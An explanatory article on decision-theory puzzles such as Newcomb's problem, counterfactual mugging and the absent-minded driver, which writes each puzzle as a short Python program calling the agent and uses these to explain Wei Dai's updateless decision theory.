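# Decision problems written as programs that call the agent

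## What are the problems, and what does it mean to write one as a program?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result of each act depends partly on the state of the world. Its usual notation is a table with a row for each act and a column for each state. Each cell contains the outcome's utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the agent. This notation assumes that the state doesn't depend on which act the agent chooses. In a small family of problems that assumption fails, or at least people disagree about whether it does. In these problems, a predictor examines the agent in advance and arranges the world to match its forecast, or the other player in a game reasons exactly as the agent does and so makes the same choice.

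In August 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a different notation for such cases in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Dai described a decision problem as a computer program that contains the agent's own decision procedure. Three older puzzles show why someone would want this notation.

### Newcomb's problem

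The physicist William Newcomb devised the first puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected action 1, and left the box empty if it expected action 2. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

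| | Predictor expected action 1 | Predictor expected action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1: opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Action 2: both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the two competing arguments in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a column by Gardner in *Scientific American*. The argument for taking one box is that the predictor has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will get the million if you take only the opaque box and $1,000 if you take both. The argument for taking both is that the million is already in the opaque box or it is not, and either way taking both leaves you $1,000 better off. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two; the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up.

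Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by its expected payoff, weighting each outcome by P(state | act), the probability of the state given the act. With a predictor that never errs, action 1 is worth $1,000,000 and action 2 is worth $1,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. Many of Gardner's readers worked out that one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff as long as the predictor is right with probability above 0.5005.

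Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. The act cannot influence the forecast, which has already been made, so the agent should use the same probability q for a full box whichever act it is considering. Action 1 is then worth q × $1,000,000, and action 2 is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Action 2 is worth more for every value of q, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. In the terms used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, one-boxing is auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it indicates a good outcome but does nothing to cause it.

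Nozick used a second story to show why we shouldn't simply side with the theory whose followers get rich. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S carried a gene for a disease that kills in middle age, and whoever inherits the gene also inherits a leaning toward the scholarly life. T had neither. The son would mildly prefer to be an academic, but choosing that career would be evidence that S was his father, so he becomes a baseball player to improve his odds of a long life. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and few would disagree, since the son's career is evidence of who his father was but has no effect on it. Anyone who one-boxes on evidential grounds needs to explain how Newcomb's problem differs.

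The causal theorist also faces an embarrassment, since two-boxers predictably leave with $1,000. The usual reply is that the set-up rewards irrationality. A softer version, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grants that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before the problem arises, but holds that the act of one-boxing is still irrational. This lets us evaluate a single act separately from the agent's general disposition to act. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, address the disposition by asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to before it found itself in the problem. On their evidential reading of that question, the answer in Newcomb's problem is to one-box.

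### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players, with no contact between them, each either cooperate or defect. The twin version adds that they reason alike and know it. The payoffs to the row player are these:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 |

A CDT agent defects because defecting gains it 2 more than cooperating, whatever the twin does. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes its reasoning as "My action will not affect that of my twin." An EDT agent reasons that an exact twin will make the same choice, so either both cooperate or both defect. It cooperates, because mutual cooperation gives it 3 and mutual defection gives it 2.

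Philosophers saw early on that each twin faces a Newcomb problem. Each twin gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 2 for defecting. In Newcomb's problem, the agent gets $1,000,000 if the predictor expected one-boxing, plus $1,000 for taking both boxes. In both problems, the large sum depends on something that matches the agent's choice without being caused by it, and the agent gets the small sum only by making the choice that goes with losing the large one. In the twin dilemma, the match comes from two minds working the same way rather than from a prediction.

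### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posted the third puzzle on LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being and an excellent predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. (Nesov had heads and tails the other way round. This is Dai's version, which is convenient for writing the problem as code.) The coin has come up heads, Omega is asking for the $100, and the agent will gain nothing by paying.

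According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both refuse to pay here. The agent has already seen heads, so paying neither causes a reward nor gives evidence that one is coming. But if the agent could choose before the toss how to respond to heads, it would choose to pay. Its expected gain would be ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, compared with $0 for an agent that would refuse. The $4,950 is an ex ante value, which is the expected utility of a way of responding, computed before any observation.

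Nesov had the agent learn of the game only after the coin has landed, so that it cannot sign a contract in advance to pay. Whether Omega gets the $100 then depends only on how the agent makes decisions. Unlike the other two puzzles, this one reveals a conflict between choosing well given what one has seen and having been the sort of agent that does well on average.

### What a story leaves open

The July 2009 LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* calls the third puzzle "the biggest hornet's nest I've ever seen on LW". Dai's proposal followed a few weeks later. He said he wrote it because flaws in existing theories kept surfacing as paradoxes, and because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who had founded the forum, seemed unlikely to publish his own alternative, Timeless Decision Theory, any time soon. Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI that can read its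 own code and must decide what that code should output. It is then easy to treat the AI's surroundings as code too.

Another reason to write the problem as a program, which applies to agents of any kind, is that Newcomb's problem told in words does not specify what the prediction depends on. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a short statement meant to capture the essence of the problem as most authors see it, and it says nothing about the mechanism except that "a highly accurate predictor" has predicted the choice. Readers fill this gap differently, and several of Gardner's correspondents said their answer depended on when the prediction was made. They would take both boxes if the predictor made its forecast before they had heard of the problem, but would try to settle on one box if it did so after they had begun to think about it, so that the predictor could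 detect this. Cooper and colleagues give a starker case, in which the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth. A causal theorist will then say that, at any time after its birth, the agent should still commit to taking both boxes.

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, blames this habit of leaving the problem abstract for the lack of any consensus after 57 years. He lists thirteen conditions for a proper Newcomb problem and notes that authors seldom or never state some of them. One is that the predictor must be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two. Another is that nothing the agent knows about itself, including its first inclination on hearing the problem, should change its estimate of that accuracy. Neal argues that the agent should take both boxes if the predictor exploits statistical patterns, but only one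 if it works by simulating the agent's thoughts. Even a reader who doubts these verdicts can accept his point about method, because two people who argue over "Newcomb's problem" with different predictors in mind may not disagree about rationality.

A program leaves less room for this, because it will not run until someone writes the line that fills the box, and that line has to refer to something.

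### From story to program

A *function* is a self-contained piece of a program that takes an *input* and returns an output. For example, a currency converter takes an amount in dollars and returns one in euros. A function's *source code* is the text of its instructions. A *call* is a place in a program where the function runs on some input and returns its output. One function can have many calls, and each runs the same source code.

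The agent's decision procedure can be written as a function, agent(x), which takes as its input x whatever the agent has observed and remembers, and returns an action. A *policy* is the complete rule that the function carries out. It gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every input the agent could receive. An agent that might see a red or a green light, and can stop or go in either case, has four policies if it does not randomise. In Newcomb's problem, every agent sees the same thing before choosing, so the input can be left blank, and a policy that does not randomise is a single number, 1 or 2.

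The rest of the story becomes a second function, world(), which calls the agent function and returns the utility of the outcome. This is the world program. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, gave a very short one for Newcomb's problem, crediting the ideas behind it to Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky. With clearer names for the boxes, and in valid Python, it reads:

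```python
def world():
    transparent = 1000
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return opaque + (transparent if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The second line puts $1,000 in the transparent box. The third line is the predictor. It runs the agent function, leaves the opaque box empty if the answer is 2, and otherwise puts $1 million in it. The fourth line is the choice. It runs the agent function again and adds up the money the agent takes.

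If agent() always returns 1, the test "is the answer 2?" fails in the third line, so the opaque box gets $1,000,000. The test fails again in the fourth line, so the agent leaves the transparent box and world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() always returns 2, the third line sets the opaque box to 0, the fourth adds the $1,000 from the transparent box, and world() returns 1,000.

The payoff table had four cells, but the program has produced only two of them. An agent that always gives the same answer can't get $1,001,000 or $0, because those outcomes require the two calls to return different answers. An agent function that tossed a fair coin at each call could reach all four cells and would average $500,500. Nozick's version rules this out with an extra clause saying that the predictor puts no money in the opaque box if it expects the agent to leave its choice to a random event. Many retellings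 of the puzzle drop this clause without comment. The four lines above also lack it, so a programmer who wants it has to add it.

The same goes for the predictor that reads DNA. If the third line looks up a gene instead of calling agent(), the only remaining call is in the fourth line. Returning 2 then brings $1,000 more than returning 1 whatever the gene is, much as the son in Nozick's story loses nothing by becoming an academic. If the gene also affects how the agent decides, as it must for the forecast to be any good, the program has to include that connection too, and it is far from obvious how to write it.

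A causal theorist can accept the four-line program and still favor taking both boxes. Working through it by hand meant changing the agent's answer in both places at once. If we instead hold the result of the third line fixed and vary only the call in the fourth, action 2 comes out $1,000 ahead, as the dominance argument says. The program doesn't settle whether to take one box or two, but it shows where the two sides disagree. Causal theorists ask what follows from a different output at a single call, while the other side asks what follows from a different output wherever the function runs. Dai built his theory on the second question.

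## How does updateless decision theory choose an output from a world program?

Dai's agent has to work out what would follow if its own code returned one output rather than another for its present input. It can't find out by running itself, because what the code should return is the very thing it is trying to decide. *Towards a New Decision Theory* uses single letters for the parts of this problem, which translate into functions as follows.

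| Dai's symbol | As code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S | agent | the agent's decision procedure |
| X | x | everything the agent remembers and perceives |
| Y | the value of agent(x) | the action |
| P1, P2, … | world1(), world2(), … | the programs whose runs the agent cares about |
| E1, E2, … | a log of each run | the execution history of each program |

An execution history is the complete record of what a program does when it runs. Dai defined utility over these histories rather than over a returned number, so his agent's preferences can depend on anything that happens during a run.

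The programmer supplies the list of world programs and a utility function U, which gives a number to every combination of histories (E1, E2, …). The agent then works in four steps:

1. It receives an input x.
2. For each action y that it could return, it supposes that agent(x) = y and asks how the programs on its list would then run. The answer is a probability distribution P_y over combinations of histories.
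3. It computes the expected utility of y, which is the sum of P_y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …) over all combinations.
4. It returns the y with the highest expected utility. Dai called this output Y*.

The probabilities in step 2 come from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". The agent needs one even if it knows every line of a world program, because it can't work out all the consequences of a long calculation. Dai left open how this subroutine would work. He also described using expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as a placeholder, and searching through every possible y as a simplification.

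Most worked examples use a simpler form of U. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, each program can have its own weight and utility, and U is the weighted sum of the utilities. With weights of ½ and ½, an action that makes world1() return 10 and world2() return 4 is worth 7. The general form also covers preferences that no weighted sum can express, such as wanting a certain book to survive in at least one of two worlds and caring little whether it survives in both.

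### Programs that call the agent and programs that match it

Step 2 requires an account of what depends on the agent's output. Dai began with the programs that call the agent function. If agent(x) returns y, every program that calls agent on x receives y from that call, and the agent can trace what happens next. He named these effects the computational consequences of y.

A world program may also contain a different function that always gives the same answers as the agent. For example, two programmers could each write a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one with a loop and the other with the formula n(n + 1)/2. Neither function calls the other, but they must return the same total. Similarly, a predictor might use different code, in a different programming language, and still match the agent on every input. Dai called the effects that the agent's choice has through such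 a function logical consequences, and his agent takes them into account as well.

A function may match the agent only partially. One of Dai's examples returns only the first bit of the agent's output. If the agent's four actions are coded as 00, 01, 10 and 11, switching from 00 to 01 doesn't change the function's result, but switching from 00 to 10 does. Another of his examples agrees with the agent on only some inputs.

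Logical consequences of an agent's output are much harder to find than direct calls to its code. An agent can find those calls by searching the program's text, but no general method can decide, for every pair of functions, whether they always give the same output for the same input. So the agent has to use its mathematical intuition to judge whether a predictor or a twin is equivalent to it, and the recommended action can depend on that judgement.

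### Why there is no separate updating step

An ordinary Bayesian agent updates on an observation by discarding the possibilities that conflict with it, then rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Dai's agent does not update, which is why people later named the theory updateless decision theory.

In many problems the omission makes no difference. Suppose that some of the programs on the agent's list call it on input x, and that the others neither call it on x nor depend in any other way on what it returns there. The expected utility of an action y then has two parts:

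expected utility of y = (weighted utility from programs that call agent on x) + C

C is the contribution of all the other programs, and it is the same for every y. A Bayesian agent would subtract C and divide the result by the total weight of the programs that call agent on x. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number can't change which action scores highest, so both agents choose the same action.

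An updateless agent playing cards in a casino can still take its hand into account, because the cards are part of its input. Only the programs that deal those cards call the agent on that input, so only they affect its choice of how to play. When a commenter on *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 LessWrong post, objected that this way of thinking would be a handicap in a casino, where a player wants to know which cards he holds, another replied along these lines that the agent does use its evidence, to identify which outcomes its decision affects.

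Dai illustrated the point with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without putting any back. Before each draw the agent gives a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. A forecast of 0.5 scores −1 either way, and a forecast that is both certain and correct scores 0. In current Python his program looks like this:

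```python
from math import log2

def world(n):
    urn = ["red"] * 5 + ["white"] * 5
    history = []
    score = 0
    while urn:
        i = n % len(urn)
        n = n // len(urn)
        ball = urn.pop(i)
        q = agent(history)
        score += log2(q if ball == "red" else 1 - q)
        history.append(ball)
    return score
```

The number n fixes the order of the draws. As n goes from 1 to 3,628,800 (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1), the program runs through every possible order of the ten balls once. In effect, the agent has a list of 3,628,800 world programs, all with equal weight. The agent's input at each call is the list of colours drawn so far.

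Take the input that consists of one red ball. Half of the programs, 1,814,400 of them, call the agent on this input. The next ball is red in 806,400 of these and white in the other 1,008,000. If the agent returns q, these calls add

806,400 × log2(q) + 1,008,000 × log2(1 − q)

to the total score over all the programs. This sum is highest when q equals the share of cases in which red comes next, which is 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9. A Bayesian who had seen one red ball would also say 4/9, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. Dai's agent reaches that answer without ever ruling out the orders that start with a white ball. Those orders don't call it on this input, so their scores belong to the constant C.

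In Dai's sample run the colours were red, red, white, white, then three reds and three whites. The agent's forecasts began 1/2, 4/9, 3/8 and 3/7, and its total score was about −7.98. Any other order would have given the same total, because all 252 possible sequences are equally likely and the base-2 logarithm of 1/252 is about −7.98. An agent that always answered 0.5 would score −10.

The two kinds of agent differ when a program doesn't present the agent with x but still depends on what the agent would return for x. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees heads would normally rule out tails. But Omega's payment on tails depends on a prediction of agent("heads"), so the tails program isn't part of the constant, and Dai's agent counts the $10,000 when it decides whether to hand over $100.

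### From choosing an output to choosing a policy

In the urn problem, the total score is a sum with a separate term for each call, so the best forecast after one red ball doesn't depend on what the agent would say after one white ball. The agent can therefore choose its output for each input separately. In February 2010, Dai reported a problem where choosing outputs separately fails.

Omega tells the agent that it has just been copied, and that one copy has the number 1 and the other has the number 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each receives $10, and otherwise neither receives anything. Counting one copy's winnings, the program is:

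```python
def world():
    return 10 if agent(1) != agent(2) else 0
```

To evaluate A, the copy with input 1 has to know what agent(1) = A implies about agent(2). If it implies that agent(2) = A, then by symmetry choosing B would imply that the other copy chooses B, so both options are worth $0. If each choice instead implies the opposite choice by the other copy, then A and B are both worth $10, and the agent breaks the tie by some rule, such as taking the first option in the alphabet. But the other copy has the same code, so it finds the same tie and also picks A, and both copies get nothing instead of the $10 they expected.

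One could fix the original algorithm by giving it a mathematical intuition on which copy 1 expects copy 2 to choose B whatever copy 1 chooses, and copy 2 likewise expects copy 1 to choose A. Each copy would then choose correctly, but whoever writes that intuition has to solve the problem first and build the solution into it.

Dai's repair was to have the agent set its input aside at the start. It first compares complete policies, of which there are four:

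| agent(1) | agent(2) | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two rows still tie, and both copies still break the tie in the same way, but this time that helps them. If both choose the third row, each looks up the entry for its own input, so the copy with input 1 returns A and the copy with input 2 returns B.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* distinguishes the two versions as UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1, and presents UDT 1.0 as evidential decision theory without the observations. The difference lies in what each theory takes as given when it computes an expected utility:

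| Theory | What it maximises | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | expected utility of an action | the action and the observation x |
| UDT 1.0 | expected utility of an action | that agent(x) returns the action |
| UDT 1.1 | expected utility of a policy | that agent follows the policy |

The flaw can also appear without a tie. In an example from the same LessWrong entry, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent believes that, whatever it chooses now, it would take $20 with probability r if the coin had landed the other way. Taking $20 is then worth 20r and taking $10 is worth 10(1 − r), so it takes $10 if r is below 1/3. If it makes the same low estimate when the coin lands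 the other way, it takes $10 then too, as it had expected. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the policies "always $20" and "always $10" and picks the first because it pays more.

Comparing whole policies takes a lot of computation. With two actions and 20 possible inputs, there are 1,048,576 deterministic policies to compare, whereas UDT 1.0 compares only two actions. The repair also relies on the copies having the same code and preferences, which ensures that they pick the same row of the table. Dai thought the result was discouraging for agents that differ in either respect. If logical links between choices aren't always enough to coordinate two copies of one agent, they are unlikely to be enough to bring different agents to a fair agreement.

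An agent that chooses a whole policy still needs a way to judge policies. In the comments on his 2009 post, Dai tried out an alternative rule. The AI's creator imagines filling in a giant lookup table, which amounts to a policy, and the AI returns whatever the creator would have entered for the present input. Dai conjectured that if the creator followed causal decision theory, the AI would take one box in Newcomb's problem but defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The creator would reason that no table entry affects the other player's choice when the players can't inspect each other's code. UDT 1.1 judges each policy by its logical consequences, so it also takes into account the choices of other players whose reasoning is tied to its own.

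In 2011 Dai devised a further version after UDT 1.1, for cases such as a prisoner's dilemma between agents with very unequal amounts of time to think. He described it in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, where he said he wasn't very happy with this version.

### Two calls with the same input

The two copies needed different answers and had different inputs. In an older puzzle from economics, the inputs are the same. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The two intersections look the same to him, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

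```python
def world():
    if agent() == "exit":
        return 0
    if agent() == "exit":
        return 4
    return 1
```

Both calls have the same blank input. If the agent function doesn't randomise, it must give the same answer at both, so the driver gets 0 by always exiting or 1 by always continuing. He can't get home, because that would require "continue" at the first call and "exit" at the second. Game theorists represent the same restriction by grouping the situations that a decision maker can't tell apart into an information set. A strategy then assigns a single action to the whole set.

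The driver can do better by leaving his choice to chance. Let p be the probability that he continues at each intersection. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he ends up at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

If the driver decides by tossing a fair coin, his expected payoff is 1.25. The payoff is highest, at 4/3, when he continues with probability p = 2/3, where the slope of the payoff curve, 4 − 6p, is zero. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that randomising can beat every fixed plan only if the decision maker may meet the same information set twice on one path. In code, this means a single run must be able to call the agent twice on the same input.

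Dai gave his solution in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a LessWrong post from September 2009. He treated the agent as a function with no randomness of its own, so he wrote the program as world(i, j) and the calls as agent(i) and agent(j), where i and j are random strings that carry no information about which intersection the driver has reached. The best the agent can do is return "exit" for one third of all possible strings and "continue" for the rest. Nothing about a particular string determines whether it should lead to an exit, so the agent has to divide up all the strings at once and then look up the one it has received. This solution already depends on choosing a whole policy, a step Dai made explicit five months later.

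Piccione and Rubinstein called the case a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan once he is on the road. Suppose he can't randomise and has decided to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he will get by continuing. Yet he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would come to an intersection. And if he decides to exit, he must conclude that he would have exited at the first intersection too. So this must be the first one, and he ought to continue.

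Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Let α be the driver's probability that he is at the first intersection. His expected payoff from there on is

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

where 4 − 3p is what he can expect if he is already at the second. If his plan was p = 2/3, he reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, which makes α equal to 0.6. With that value the formula recommends p = 1/3. A driver who followed this advice at both intersections would average 1, less than the 4/3 he had planned for.

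A commenter on Dai's post explained that the formula counts a trip through both intersections twice, once at each, although the driver receives only one payoff for it. The commenter also repeated the calculation with α = 1/(1 + p) instead of a fixed α, since a driver who continues more often will more often find himself at the second intersection. The best p was then about 0.53, which is still not 2/3.

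In the economics paper *The Absent-Minded Driver*, which has the same title as Dai's post, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is any inconsistency. In their approach, as Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe it in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, the driver at an intersection controls only his present action and treats his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one, so that α is again 0.6. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he gains nothing by departing from his plan.

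Aumann and his colleagues vary one call and hold the other fixed, as a causal theorist does in Newcomb's problem. Here this gives the same answer as varying both calls together, but the two methods give different results if the driver can't randomise. A driver who always continues would gain by exiting just this once, and one who always exits would gain by continuing once, so neither choice is stable on their test. Varying both calls together still gives an answer, which is to continue, for a payoff of 1.

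Dai counted this against their approach, and wondered why they hadn't simply told the driver to recompute the best plan at each intersection and follow it. UDT does essentially that. It never uses α, the probability of being at the first intersection, and Dai admitted in the comments that a theory without that probability "doesn't seem very satisfying" as an account of what the driver should believe.

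## What do Newcomb's problem, the twin dilemma and counterfactual mugging look like as code?

If the predictor is perfect and the agent doesn't randomise, each of these problems fits into a few lines of Python, and a reader can find the best policy by hand. For each policy, the reader replaces every call agent(x) with the action the policy gives for x, runs the resulting program and records the number it returns. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* suggested a version of this method for programs whose calls are easy to spot. Slepnev conceded that his method, which searches for proofs about the program, adds little in those cases.

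### Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's four-line program is easier to compare with the others if the prediction and the choice each have a line of their own:

```python
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    choice = agent()
    large = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    small = 1000 if choice == 2 else 0
    return large + small
```

The program calls the agent twice in the same run, each time with a blank input, and the payoff depends on both results. As before, a policy of 1 returns 1,000,000 and a policy of 2 returns 1,000.

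The predictor moves first in the story. Swapping the first two lines of the function makes the agent choose first instead, but the program still returns the same number. Timing would matter only if it affected what the predictor could run, as it does for the predictor that reads DNA.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Write C for cooperating and D for defecting, with the agent's own move first in each pair:

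```python
def world():
    payoff = {("C", "C"): 3, ("C", "D"): 0,
              ("D", "C"): 5, ("D", "D"): 2}
    mine = agent()
    twins = agent()
    return payoff[mine, twins]
```

The program again calls the agent twice with a blank input in a single run, and the payoff depends on both calls. A policy of cooperating returns 3 and a policy of defecting returns 2. No policy reaches the 5 or the 0, just as no policy reaches some of the outcomes in Newcomb's problem.

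How much these two numbers prove depends on what it means to change the agent's policy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes twins who know that they have identical source code and that it will compile into the same policy for both. (Compiling turns source code into a form a machine can run.) One could change the policy physically, by altering the compiled code on the agent's own machine. The twin's machine stays as it was, so the agent varies `mine`, holds `twins` fixed, and defects. Or one could change it logically, by supposing that the source code compiles differently everywhere. Then `mine` and `twins` change together, and the agent cooperates.

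MacDermott and colleagues see a gap in the logical reading. An agent can learn the effects of a physical change by experiment, but nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how it would learn the effects of a logical change. This gap is easy to miss in a world program because the programmer specifies those effects by writing the same function name twice.

In the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's version of the twin dilemma, two clones serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. Schwarz concludes that rational clones will confess, even though irrational clones who stayed silent would do better. The program also ranks silence above confession, so the dispute is over whether the better result makes silence rational.

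The twins might also be able to tell themselves apart. Suppose one learns that she is the row player and the other that she is the column player. The last three lines become:

```python
    row = agent("row")
    column = agent("column")
    return payoff[row, column]
```

A policy now has two entries, and all four payoffs are within reach. It also matters whose payoff world() returns, which made no difference while the twins had to move alike. As written, the program returns the row player's, and the best policy is for row to defect and column to cooperate, which returns 5. That would suit an agent that cares only about the row player, even when it is the column player itself. An agent that gives the two players equal weight would look at the average instead:

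| agent("row") | agent("column") | Row player gets | Column player gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | D | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| D | C | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| D | D | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Mutual cooperation again gives the highest average payoff, but this time the result depends on the exact payoffs. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the two mixed policies would average 3.5 and beat mutual cooperation. Twins with blank inputs would still be choosing between 3 and 2. If each twin cares only about her own winnings, the row player prefers one mixed policy and the column player the other. Dai's method for coordinating two numbered copies doesn't help here, because it relies on the copies having the same preferences.

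### Counterfactual mugging

Dai included a program for counterfactual mugging in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent starts with $100, so that it has something to hand over. Dai used a separate function, Omega_Predict, to forecast the agent's response to heads, and didn't show its code. If the forecast is perfect, a call to the agent can take its place:

```python
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
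    if coin == "heads":
        if agent("heads") == "pay":
            balance -= 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if agent("heads") == "pay":
            balance += 10000
    return balance
```

The program for counterfactual mugging contains two calls to the agent, both with the input "heads", but each run reaches only one of them. In world("heads") the agent decides whether to hand over its money. In world("tails") Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads. The final balance depends only on the call reached in that run. No line calls agent("tails"), because nobody asks the agent for anything on tails. A policy therefore needs only an entry for "heads".

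| agent("heads") | world("heads") | world("tails") | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average gives each side of the coin a weight of ½, although it is debatable whether an agent that has seen heads should still use those weights. The starting balance adds $100 to both averages, so paying is still ahead by $4,950. An agent that rules out world("tails") when it sees heads considers only the world("heads") column, where refusing leaves it with $100 and paying leaves it with $0.

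In counterfactual mugging, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the run in which the agent chooses contains no prediction that a causal theorist could hold fixed. People disagree about whether the agent should still care about a run it knows it isn't in.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The agent sees whether the large box contains the million before it decides whether to take that box alone or both. MacDermott and colleagues specify that the predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing it full. As code:

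```python
def world():
    large = 1000000 if agent("full") == 1 else 0
    seen = "full" if large > 0 else "empty"
    choice = agent(seen)
    return large + (1000 if choice == 2 else 0)
```

There are two calls in one run, and the payoff depends on both. The predictor's call always has the input "full". The input to the agent's own call is whatever the agent sees, which depends on the result of the predictor's call. So the agent's policy helps to determine what the agent will observe. With two possible inputs and two actions, there are four policies:

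| agent("full") | agent("empty") | Large box | Agent takes | world() returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | full | large box only | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | full | large box only | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | empty | large box only | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | empty | both boxes | 1,000 |

The policies in the top two rows tie because an agent that takes one box on seeing the million never finds the large box empty. If the predictor had any chance of error, it would be better to take one box when the large one is full and both when it is empty. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that this policy has an expected payoff of $990,010 with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the large box is wrongly empty and the agent takes the $1,000.

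No policy returns 1,001,000, even though an agent that sees the million in the large box seems able to get that much by taking both boxes. A CDT agent takes both because its choice can't affect the contents. An EDT agent does too, because it can already see the contents and its choice gives it no further evidence about them. Both agents would also take two boxes if the large one were empty, so they follow the policy in the bottom row and get $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues point out that either agent would, if it could, commit beforehand to taking one box on seeing the million.

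Some versions of the story say only that the predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to take one box, without saying what the agent will have seen. The program would then have to begin like this:

```python
    large = 1000000 if agent(seen) == 1 else 0
    seen = "full" if large > 0 else "empty"
```

Python stops with an error at the first of these lines, because `seen` has no value yet. Swapping the lines doesn't help, since then `large` has no value. For each policy, we can still ask which states of the box would make the prediction correct. The prediction is correct with a full box if `agent("full")` is 1, and with an empty box if `agent("empty")` is 2.

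| agent("full") | agent("empty") | States of the box that make the prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | full |
| 1 | 2 | full or empty |
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 2 | empty |

An agent that takes one box if it sees the million and both if it doesn't will make either prediction come true, so the story doesn't determine whether the agent finds the million. An agent with the opposite policy will make either prediction false, so the predictor can't have the accuracy the story requires.

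MacDermott and colleagues describe two ways to deal with this contrary agent. The philosopher Christopher Meacham barred agents from having such a policy, or decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make every accurate prediction depend on the agent's policy and not on the decision it ends up making. A forecast of agent("full") meets this condition, because the predictor can make it before anyone knows what the agent will see. In the program that does run, the contrary agent finds an empty box, takes it alone and gets nothing. The prediction is still correct, because it only covered what the agent would do on seeing the million.

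### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure but a less exotic predictor. An agent is stuck in the desert and has no money with it. A driver will take it to town if he expects it to pay him once they arrive, and he predicts this perfectly. In town, the agent no longer needs the driver, so paying him is a pure loss. Chris Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018) sets the utility of being left in the desert at −1,000,000 and the cost of paying at 50.

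```python
def world():
    if agent("town") != "pay":
        return -1000000
    if agent("town") == "pay":
        return -50
    return 0
```

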